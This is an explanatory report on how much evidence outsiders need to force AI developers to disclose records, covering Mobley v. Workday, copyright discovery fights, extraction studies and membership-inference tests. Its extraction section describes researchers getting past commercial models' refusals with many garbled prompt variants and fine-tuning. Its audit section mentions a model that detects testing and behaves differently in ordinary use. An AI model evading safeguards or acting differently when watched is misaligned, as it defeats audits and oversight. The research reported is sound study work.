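# How Much Evidence Outsiders Need to Compel Access to AI Developers' Records and Models

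## The records AI developers hold and the ways outsiders can demand them

AI developers hold nearly all the evidence of how they made their systems and how those systems behave. An outsider who suspects copying, discrimination or danger can sometimes force a developer to open its records through a court or a regulator. The side that wants access (the requesting party) normally has to present some evidence or allegation, called a threshold showing, before anyone can compel the side that holds the material (the producing party) to hand it over.

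Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, depends on records of this kind. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's software rejected him because of his race, age and disability, but he could not see how it treated other applicants.

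That gap matters because the surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. Proving this requires comparing results across many applicants, and Mobley had only his own. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and allowed part of an amended complaint to proceed that July. The judge reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday's systems rely on biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

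The plaintiffs then asked for Workday's tests of its software for bias and for data on applicants from Workday's customers. A magistrate judge denied both requests on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not have legal control over the applicant data, although some employers that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to get it from Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it files with the federal government, since Workday hires with the same tools.

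In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two of its arguments. Workday says "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery contains no ages. The court has not ruled on either argument and will hear the motion in March 2027.

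### Needing evidence to get evidence

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22. A requesting party needs information held by the producing party to justify its request, but the producing party need not release that information until the request is justified. The paper calls the result the "privatization of proof", in which private companies control the evidence that outsiders need to justify asking for it.

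They sort the companies' arguments into objections to the request (a general description of the system is enough, or a human made the real decision) and objections to production (trade secrets, users' privacy, expense). Many of these objections are reasonable on their own, but problems arise when a court accepts both kinds at once.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that litigants had unequal access to evidence long before AI. They found their cases through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports, citations and database searches, so their paper is good evidence of how litigants can need evidence to obtain evidence, but it doesn't reliably show how often this defeats a sound claim.

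Even a party that has won the right to discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce evidence, has to know that a record exists before asking for it. According to Cen and colleagues, authors suing Meta over its Llama models learned of two internal catalogs, which showed approvals for acquiring pirated books, only from a hyperlink in a document Meta had produced. In a similar dispute, the New York Times and other outlets accuse OpenAI of hiding evidence and want the court to penalize it, as O'Brien and Noveck reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). In a motion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), the outlets allege that OpenAI repeatedly denied being able to run the searches they had requested, and that they learned otherwise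 only when its witness testified a second time.

### What the records can prove and what opening them can cost

Training data can settle whether a developer copied a particular work. In January 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give a group of authors a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) recounts that OpenAI had offered only documents of 20,000 words or more, and the authors replied that a subset could not reveal every copy. Developers treat their choice and mixture of data as a trade secret. The files can also be so large that producing them is a serious expense, and each extra copy must be secured.

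Evaluation records document a developer's tests of what its model can do and how it behaves, and the results. They can prove what the company knew and when. A test showing that a hiring tool marked down older applicants, dated before the tool went on sale, would help a plaintiff more than most outside experiments could. One drawback of disclosure is that a company that expects its test results to be used against it in court may test less, or test through its lawyers. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers, already calls the Mobley ruling a "roadmap" and advises having counsel select the data from the start. Disclosing tests for dangerous capabilities carries a further risk, since a full record may show how to make the model behave dangerously.

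Internal documents (emails, design notes, approvals) are the best evidence of intent, and they also reveal the most about a business and the people in it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a court order for portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president.

Output logs, the records of users' prompts and the model's answers, show what the model did in ordinary use rather than in a test. A publisher suing a developer can search them for its own articles, but most of the users whose privacy is at stake have no part in the suit. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections that a magistrate judge relied on when she ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs: a sample cut down from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which limits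 who may see the material and how they may use it. Logs also disappear if nobody orders the developer to keep them.

Source code can show whether a program works as its maker describes. Cen and colleagues give the example of a DNA-matching program. Outsiders who audited its code found that it discarded some weakly informative genetic data, which the published method had not disclosed. Later work found that this overstated the likelihood of guilt. The source code for a modern AI model reveals less, because most of the model's behavior comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote, but competitors could still learn a good deal from it. In the New York Times case, according to Debevoise, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

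Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model. An expert who has them can run any test, look inside the model as it works, and check the exact version in dispute. But anyone with a copy can also run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and no court order can reliably recover a leaked copy. Black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, is often enough to answer the legal question and carries far less risk. Cen and colleagues consider a hypothetical publisher suing over reproduced articles and conclude that a request for the weights would probably fail the three-part test they propose for courts. Their table of real disputes lists no request for a language model's weights.

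Having the material may not be enough either. Cen and colleagues list expertise, computing power and software infrastructure among the things that developers have and challengers usually lack. A plaintiff gains little from obtaining a huge dataset if they cannot afford to search it.

### Where a lawsuit decides access

A US civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what the defendant did and which laws it broke. Filing a complaint does not give the plaintiff access to the defendant's records. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. The motion argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if everything in the complaint is true, which the employment lawyer Heather Bussing calls "basically a legal 'So what?'" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Since 2007, the alleged facts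 must also make the claim plausible, not merely possible. The judge rules only on the claim, but the ruling also determines access to records because a plaintiff who loses normally never reaches discovery. In June 2026, a judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI at this stage because, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

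Plaintiffs who reach discovery send written requests for documents and question witnesses under oath. The producing party complies, objects, or does some of each, and the lawyers negotiate. If they fail to agree, the requesting party files a motion to compel and a judge reviews the disputed items. Each record must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the burden of producing it must be proportional to the needs of the case. Privilege can still protect a relevant record from disclosure. A party also has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control," so it may not have to produce records that someone else owns. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the loss of the applicant data in Mobley to a contract term under which Workday's customers own their content. A judge who orders production can set conditions through a protective order.

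A court can speed up discovery. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that by mid-October Apple had an order for expedited access to a limited set of records and several depositions. The judge called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken," according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

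The later stages of a lawsuit mostly use the evidence that discovery has produced. Plaintiffs who want to sue as a group must persuade the judge that their claims belong together. At summary judgment, the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide, and if it does, the case goes to trial. Many suits settle before then. Cen and colleagues report that in their cases, disclosure itself often led to settlement when it exposed clear flaws in a system, which helps explain why both sides fight so hard over access.

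### Regulators and the other legal showings

A regulator with investigative powers can demand a company's records without suing anyone. In the US, if the company refuses, the agency can ask a judge to enforce the demand. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and access to certain models. Rejected applicants and independent researchers cannot use these powers themselves. They can send a regulator what they have found, but they cannot make it act and may never see what it obtains.

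The law has other thresholds for other requesters. The common ones run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Showing | What the requester must present | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good-faith belief | An honest belief, after reasonable inquiry, that supporting evidence exists or will probably turn up | A lawyer signing a US complaint |
| Reasonable relevance | A link between the material and an inquiry within the agency's authority | Agency subpoenas |
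| Credible basis | Some evidence from which a court could infer possible wrongdoing | Shareholders seeking company records in Delaware |
| Plausibility | Alleged facts that, if true, allow a reasonable inference of liability | Surviving a motion to dismiss |
| Particularized need | Specific reasons why this requester needs this item | Secret grand jury records; source code in some criminal cases |
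| Probable cause | Facts that make it fairly probable a search will find evidence of a crime | Search warrants |

The standards in the table measure different things, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. A shareholder must present some evidence to show a credible basis, while a plaintiff can meet the plausibility standard with untested allegations, so on that point the order of those two rows could be reversed. Reasonable relevance concerns the reach of an agency's authority and may require no suspicion. Probable cause is a judgment about likelihood, whereas the Supreme Court has said that plausibility is "not akin to a 'probability requirement.'"

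Particularized need is the oddest standard to apply here, because someone with a strong case can fail it by seeming not to need more information. In a California murder case known as *Chubbs*, an appeals court denied the defense the source code of a DNA-analysis program because the defense had not shown a particularized need for it. Cen and colleagues note that the defense expert's good understanding of the program's published method counted against the request.

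### The two errors

Any threshold a court or legislature sets will sometimes block a requester whose suspicion was right, and the records that would have proved the claim will not be disclosed. It will also sometimes let through a requester whose suspicion is baseless, and the party producing the records then bears the expense and exposure for no purpose. Lawyers call a baseless search a "fishing expedition," and the proportionality rule exists partly to prevent such searches.

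A stricter threshold reduces baseless grants but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose 100 people ask for access and 30 of them have good claims. A lenient judge grants access to 27 of those 30 and to 35 of the other 70, while a strict judge grants it to 15 and 7. The strict judge prevents 28 more pointless disclosures but shuts out 12 more people with good claims. That is worth doing only if refusing one good claim does less harm than about 2.3 pointless disclosures (28 divided by 12). Strictness is probably a mistake for a batch of emails under a protective order, but it is much easier to defend for model weights, because a single leak may be permanent.

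Real courts do not have these numbers, and the one for wrongful refusals is especially hard to get. A company that had to open its files to no purpose can document what it spent. After a wrongful refusal, the files stay closed, so nobody outside the company can tell that the refusal was wrong.

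## What outsiders can show without inside access

A threshold showing has to rest on evidence that the requesting party can collect before receiving any records. For an AI system, this evidence is mostly the system's outputs and decisions, public documents, and whatever insiders are willing to tell. Some of it is close to conclusive and some is nearly worthless, depending mainly on how often the same evidence would turn up against a developer who had done nothing wrong.

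The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports an allegation. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the allegation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the allegation is false. In an invented example, a judge starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a developer trained on a certain archive. A test catches 40% of true cases and gives false alarms in 1% of false ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 40. Out of 1,000 such disputes, the allegation is true in 100 and false in 900. The test flags 40 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, so the allegation is true in 40 of the 49 flagged cases, or about 82%. If the test gave false alarms in 20% of the false cases, it would flag 180 of the 900. The likelihood ratio would be 2, and the probability would rise only to about 18% (40 out of 220).

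Both tests catch the same share of true cases, so an expert who reports only that share tells the judge very little. Even the better test misses most true cases, so a negative result lowers the probability only from 10% to about 6% and doesn't clear the developer.

### Near-verbatim outputs

An outsider's most persuasive evidence of copying is the copied text itself. In an extraction test, the tester gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the author's words. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or about 37 words. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) estimates the risk of a false match as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of outputs that could plausibly have followed. Continuing "1 2 3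 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing because hardly any other continuation is likely, but a long, unusual passage has so many plausible continuations that the false-positive rate is practically zero.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. About every ten characters in each book, they prompted the model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is demanding because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely,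 and the team regenerated nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words.

Commercial models are harder to test because they have safeguards and their developers don't release the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on four such models. The team gave each model the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, then repeatedly asked for more. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The continuation runs cost between about $1 and $120. A plain request worked on Gemini and Grok, but the team had to try hundreds or thousands of garbled versions of the instruction on Claude and GPT-4.1.

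Those are the best results, but most of the team's runs on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and all four models failed at the first step. That is reassuring, but one book is not enough to measure an error rate.

A failed extraction does not show that the developer left the book out of its training data. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which may reflect its safeguards rather than what it had memorized. Extracting a famous book also provides little evidence about an obscure author's book, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues think their results complicate class actions as well as developers' defenses. An extracted passage also does not show where the developer got it, since popular books are quoted all over the web.

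### A disputed extraction study

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported extracting much more text after fine-tuning three commercial models (training them further on a small set of examples) to expand plot summaries into full prose. They gave the fine-tuned models summaries of books not included in those examples and took 100 outputs for each excerpt. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

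Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers that measurement invalid. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies, published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the criticized paper in court. The 85–90% figure counts any match of five or more words, anywhere in the book, in any of the outputs. Five words can match by chance. The summaries in the prompts also contained names, events and phrases from the book in their original order, so a capable model could reassemble a matching phrase from them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, that paper reports 20–51% coverage but no output with a matching run of more than 20 words from the corresponding excerpt.

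Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They compared books with outputs written for unrelated books and got an average of 11.1%, against 35.2% and 48.5% in their two main experiments. But the prompts for the comparison outputs summarized the unrelated books, so this check cannot detect words that come from a summary of the book being tested. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training, which would detect them.

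The long matches are much better evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine. Some outputs contained more than 400 consecutive words of a book, and passages of 50 words or more made up 68.9% of *Coraline* as reproduced by the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Those passages would be a strong exhibit for a plaintiff, while the defense could easily attack the 85–90% figure.

### Testing whether one text was in the training data

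Models never reproduce most of their training text, so researchers also look for less direct evidence that a document was used in training. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to the tokens in text it was trained on. A membership inference test uses these probabilities to score a document and flags it as likely training data if the score passes a cutoff. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge these tests by how much training data they correctly identify at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

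Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can know the false-positive rate in a real dispute. To call a score suspicious, the accuser has to show that it would be rare if the developer had not used the text. The relevant rate is therefore the probability that the test flags this text in a model trained without it. Measuring that probability requires retraining the same model on everything except the text, ideally many times. An outsider doesn't know what else was in the training data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and could rarely afford to repeat the training.

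The usual substitute is to run the test on text published after the model's training data ended. But newer articles discuss newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to membership. Comparing texts from just before and after the cutoff reduces the problem, but it helps only with texts from that short period, and stated cutoff dates can be wrong.

Another approach compares a published work with drafts its author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that a model can favor the published version without having been trained on it. In their thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne." A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the books' publication led to many web pages about Harry Potter.

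Even perfectly matched texts would not fully answer the objection, because they only show how one model scores many texts. That model might score the disputed text unusually by chance, even without having been trained on it. To check for this, the accuser needs to know how models trained without the disputed text would score it.

This argument is about proof, but a threshold showing usually requires less. A test whose false-positive rate is uncertain but probably low could still justify a request for records. So it matters how well the tests perform when someone can measure them properly.

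*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model received it. The researchers repeated the last stage of training after swapping in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the institute's original model, which was trained without those documents.

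Researchers found that one appearance in the training data leaves a real but very small trace. The table turns the error rates they reported into likelihood ratios and applies each to a 10% prior. In the last row, the test compares 13 documents from a collection with 13 similar documents that were not in the training data.

| What the tester has | True cases caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
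| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One document, included once; no comparison model | At most 1.6% | 1% | At most 1.6 | At most 15% |
| One document, included once; exact comparison model | 3.8% | 1% | 3.8 | 30% |
| One document, included eight times; exact comparison model | 79% | 1% | 79 | 90% |
| Thirteen matched pairs; exact comparison model | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |

The figure for eight copies is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs. Results also varied by type of text. With a separate cutoff for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full research papers.

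These results partly answer Zhang and colleagues. A version of the model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as an exact twin, so an outsider does not need the twin. But training that version still requires the developer's data, and if the developer has published all of it, an outsider has little need for the test. For a closed model, an outsider would at best be in the position shown in the table's first row, and often in a worse one, because the companies' interfaces may not reveal token probabilities.

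Membership inference tests can also flag texts that are not in the training data but resemble ones that are. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this happens often and warned that a defendant could use it to discredit an auditor in front of a jury. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about near-copies. For a news agency whose stories appear on hundreds of sites, a positive score may show only that the developer collected a copy of the story from somewhere.

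Developers could deliberately weaken the evidence by training on paraphrased text. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, fine-tuned models on paraphrased documents and found that nine membership tests became much less accurate, although the models still learned the content. Their scenario assumes that the judge never sees the training data. This fits the period before discovery well, but it is too pessimistic for US litigation overall, because courts have ordered searches of training data.

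### Collections and planted text

A publisher or an archive usually wants to know whether thousands of documents were used in training, so it can combine weak evidence from each one. Dataset inference does this by combining the scores of many documents and comparing them with the scores of similar documents that were definitely not in the training data. In the OLMo experiment, the test needed 13 pairs with a close comparison model and 87 with an earlier public version of the model as the comparison.

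Suitable unused documents are hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on part of a randomly split set of blog posts. Even though one author had written all the posts, dataset inference wrongly reported that the model had trained on posts it had not, because the two groups differed slightly. A larger collection does not fix this, since a constant difference between the groups looks more significant as the sample grows. In the OLMo experiment, papers outside the training data still became more predictable because the model had trained on other papers from the same site, and this effect was larger than that of including a paper.

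The blog-post researchers proposed using artificial documents as the unused set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that on small collections, this version of the test mostly detects the difference between real and artificial text.

Other researchers have made dataset inference work without token probabilities, which would let outsiders use it on commercial models. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the disputed collection, measures how much its outputs change, and reports strong results even on models available only through a company's interface. The method still needs a set of documents known to be absent from the model's training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works from outputs, but not if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

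Authors can avoid the comparison problem by adding a canary, a random string, to a document before publishing it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Suppose a newspaper picks one string at random from a list of a million and hides it in an article's code. Later it checks how much probability the model assigns to each string on the list. If the developer never used the article, the hidden string has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of ranking among the 1,000 most probable. The newspaper knows this false-positive rate without retraining anything, provided the choice was random and nobody copied the string elsewhere. A watermark works in a similar way by slightly favoring certain words throughout a text.

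*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 73 for one canary design, which would raise a 10% prior to about 89%. The figure comes from simulations, so a court should treat it as a forecast. Canaries also cannot help with work that is already online without them, and a developer's data-cleaning software might remove them.

### Tests of automated decisions

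Someone who suspects discrimination can run a paired test by submitting many pairs of applications that match in everything relevant but differ in, say, the applicant's apparent age. If age has no effect, each pair with different outcomes is equally likely to favor the older or the younger applicant.

Suppose the two applicants get different outcomes in 40 pairs, and the younger one wins in 30 of them. By chance alone, the younger applicant would win 30 or more about once in 900 tries. With only eight such pairs, the younger applicant would win six or more, the same proportion, about 14% of the time. Unlike a membership test, a paired test has a known false-alarm rate, because the tester assigns the ages at random. The share of biased systems it catches depends on how strong the bias is and how many pairs the tester can send.

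Outsiders may be unable to send enough paired applications, because hiring software usually runs behind an employer's application page, and each false application takes time and may break the site's rules. Derek Mobley had no paired test, but his complaint survived based on the number and timing of his own rejections. A paired test also covers only the jobs, dates and characteristics the tester chose. It can show that the process treats people differently, but not whether the software, an employer's settings or a human reviewer caused the difference.

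Claimants who can't experiment often use statistics that others have collected. Cen and colleagues describe two Black homeowners who sued the insurer State Farm, citing a 2021 survey. In the survey, Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork, and white policyholders were almost a third more likely to have a claim processed within a month. Such gaps may reflect bias, but they can also reflect differences in the damage or the policies unless the survey accounts for them. State Farm admitted using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but argued that its employees decided each claim individually, which the survey alone cannot confirm or refute.

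Error rates reported in the press need similar care. UnitedHealth was sued over software that predicts how much care patients need, and public reports put the software's error rate at roughly 90%. If a rate like that comes from denials overturned on appeal, it covers only the people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who gave up.

### Incident reports, insiders and the developer's own publications

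An incident report records something that went wrong, ideally with the date, the model version, the prompt and the full output. A good report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar uses went well. Fifty reports of dangerous medical advice would suggest a much higher failure rate if they came from 10,000 conversations than if they came from a billion. Several reports may also describe the same event. A report is much stronger if other people can reproduce the failure, because a court then doesn't have to rely on one user's account.

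Whistleblowers can reveal what the company knew and which records would prove it, which no outside test can do. If a former employee can name a safety test and say when the company ran it, a plaintiff can request the records of that test instead of "all evaluations." Whistleblower accounts have no known false-alarm rate, so a judge has to consider how the person knew, how specific the account is, and whether anything else supports it. An employee may have seen only part of a project or have a grievance, and a confidentiality agreement may make speaking up risky.

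A developer's own publications are easier to use and hard for the developer to dispute. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama models listed Books3 among their training data, so authors could check whether Books3 contained their books. Cen and colleagues recount that Meta withheld the mix of data for Llama 2 "for competitive reasons." Disclosing training data gives plaintiffs evidence, so companies have a reason to publish less.

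Outsiders can also use a company's own promises. In the UnitedHealth case, the insurer's policies stated that physicians would make care decisions, and Cen and colleagues say the contract claims survived because of this. The patients could compare the promise with their own treatment without first proving how the software worked.

According to Ertan and colleagues, the 2025 decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which found that training on books was lawful, relied entirely on documents and company admissions rather than technical tests. Ahmed and colleagues add that the judges in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* noted that the plaintiffs had not shown the models reproducing substantial parts of their books. The later extraction studies show that such evidence was obtainable for some books and models.

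### What black-box testing misses

Extraction and paired tests both use black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the minimum for an informative audit. This access lets an auditor test the actual system, whatever its internal design, without having to trust the developer's description.

An auditor sees only the behavior that the chosen prompts bring out. Liu and colleagues compared the original Llama 3.1 405B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The original readily reproduced parts of books, while the instruction-following version produced almost none. Fine-tuning that version brought most of the text back, so the model had still contained it. An outsider who could only send prompts might have concluded that the text was not there.

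Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits require more than querying the model. With the weights, auditors can fine-tune the model, and with documentation, they can learn what the developer already tested and target their own tests better. Outside testing is even less informative when a model can detect that it is being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

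Outputs also rarely show why a system produced them. Cen and colleagues point out that a person who sees only their own data and risk score can't tell whether the score reflects their individual history, a pattern in their group, or a tool designed for a different population. Each explanation could matter differently in court.

Finally, the system may change before anyone can check a result. Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. An outsider who hopes to use a test in court should therefore save the exact prompts, settings, dates and full outputs, and promptly ask the developer to preserve the version tested.

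## How US courts decide whether a complaint earns discovery

A plaintiff in federal court can reach discovery without proving anything. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim," and the judge takes the alleged facts as true. The dispute is over how many facts a plaintiff must allege and how strongly those facts must suggest wrongdoing. The Supreme Court raised the requirement in 2007 and confirmed in 2009 that the new standard applies to all federal civil claims.

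### From Conley to Iqbal

In *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), Black railroad workers accused their union of failing to protect them from discrimination. The Supreme Court said a judge should not dismiss a complaint unless it appeared "beyond doubt" that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" entitling him to relief. Lawyers cited this rule for fifty years. Taken literally, it let a plaintiff allege a wrong first and look for the facts in discovery.

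The Court retired the phrase in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). The plaintiffs, suing on behalf of local phone and internet customers, alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to obstruct new competitors and stay out of one another's territories. Antitrust law forbids such an agreement, but it doesn't forbid companies from doing the same things independently. The plaintiffs inferred the agreement from the companies' similar behavior. The Court found this insufficient because each company had its own reasons to resist new competitors and stay in its own territory. The behavior was about as likely without an agreement as with one, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

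The Court required only enough facts to create "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of an agreement. It added that a well-pleaded complaint may proceed even if the judge doubts the plaintiff will ever prove it.

*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) arose from the investigation of the September 11 attacks. Federal agents arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, in November 2001 and later moved him to a maximum-security unit in Brooklyn, where guards locked detainees in their cells 23 hours a day. He alleged that guards beat him, and that Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI Director Robert Mueller had adopted a policy of holding men like him in harsh conditions because of their race, religion or national origin. The Supreme Court considered only the claims against Ashcroft and Mueller, and ruled for them 5 to 4.

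Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion set out a two-step test. A judge first sets aside allegations that merely state a legal conclusion, then assumes that the remaining facts are true and asks, using "judicial experience and common sense," whether they make the claim plausible. Iqbal lost his most important allegations at the first step, including the statements that Ashcroft was the policy's "principal architect" and that he and Mueller had "willfully and maliciously agreed" to it. The remaining allegations were that the FBI had detained thousands of Arab Muslim men under Mueller and that both officials had approved restrictive detention until the FBI cleared each detainee. The majority thought a lawful search for people connected to the attacks was a more likely explanation. BLS Library Blog's *Iqbal and End of Notice Pleading* (2009) objected that the Court had replaced the plaintiff's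 allegations with its own "likely explanations."

Appeals courts rarely apply the steps separately. *Conclusory Pleading on the U.S. Courts of Appeals After Iqbal*, a study of 1,978 appeals decided between *Iqbal* and the end of 2019, found that judges almost never assess a complaint's allegations one by one. They usually decide whether the allegations as a whole, or one key assertion, are too conclusory to be plausible. A plaintiff therefore can't count on a judge crediting each good fact separately, and needs facts that together support the key assertion.

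### The cost of discovery and the facts plaintiffs lack

The Court adopted the stricter rule mainly because of the cost of discovery. In *Twombly* it cited a 1999 memorandum reporting that discovery makes up as much as 90% of litigation costs when the parties use it actively, and reasoned that defendants facing such bills will settle even weak cases. That figure describes expensive cases, so it is poor evidence about ordinary lawsuits.

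The Supreme Court also doubted that judges could keep discovery small. A search for an unspecified agreement among unnamed employees of several huge companies, over seven years, would be hard to confine. A demand for every safety test a developer ever ran would also be hard to confine. Checking whether a dataset contains one author's books is a much narrower task, even if the dataset is enormous, so the Court's reasoning applies less well to that kind of suit.

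Even *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*, an essay proposing to amend the rules, acknowledges that the standard has benefits. Judges can end weak suits before they become expensive, and businesses may spend less on guarding against frivolous ones. Plaintiffs also have a reason to investigate before filing and to put what they find in the complaint. It is fair to expect this of a publisher who suspects copying, since some extraction tests researchers ran on commercial models cost only a few dollars.

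The standard is much less fair to someone like Derek Mobley, who could not see how Workday's software scored anyone else. Plaintiffs like him face the catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, which the essay counts among the standard's main drawbacks. The rule blocks these plaintiffs whether or not the defendant did what they suspect. Civin and Adegbile, in an issue brief on civil rights cases, called the result "dismissal first, trial never." The defendant does not have to deny the allegations, because a motion to dismiss comes before the formal answer to the complaint.

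The legal scholar William Hubbard disagrees that the standard causes the problem. According to *Codifying Plausibility Discovery*, he argues that lawyers would plead detailed facts under any rule, because a detailed complaint signals a strong case and raises the likely settlement. Plaintiffs without those facts would rarely sue, because they would probably lose. The essay replies that Twombly and Iqbal both sued without them, that some lawyers take cases for the public interest, and that others reasonably expect discovery to supply the missing proof. This reply is convincing evidence that such plaintiffs exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

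Cavallini, in *Beyond Probability; Plausibility as Coherence in Asymmetric Litigation*, argues that judges who accept a defendant's lawful explanation at the pleading stage are deciding a factual dispute before anyone has gathered evidence. He would let such an explanation defeat a complaint only if it exposed a contradiction in the plaintiff's own account. He presents this test as compatible with *Twombly*, which is hard to accept. The telephone customers in that case gave a consistent account and still lost, because the facts fit lawful behavior equally well. His warning is still useful for AI cases, where a developer can nearly always offer a lawful explanation that only its own records could test.

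### How Mobley's complaint passed

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024. According to Proskauer (2024), she found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory. His second complaint, which she ruled on in July 2024, identified the challenged practice as Workday's own screening of applicants and described a sample of his applications in detail.

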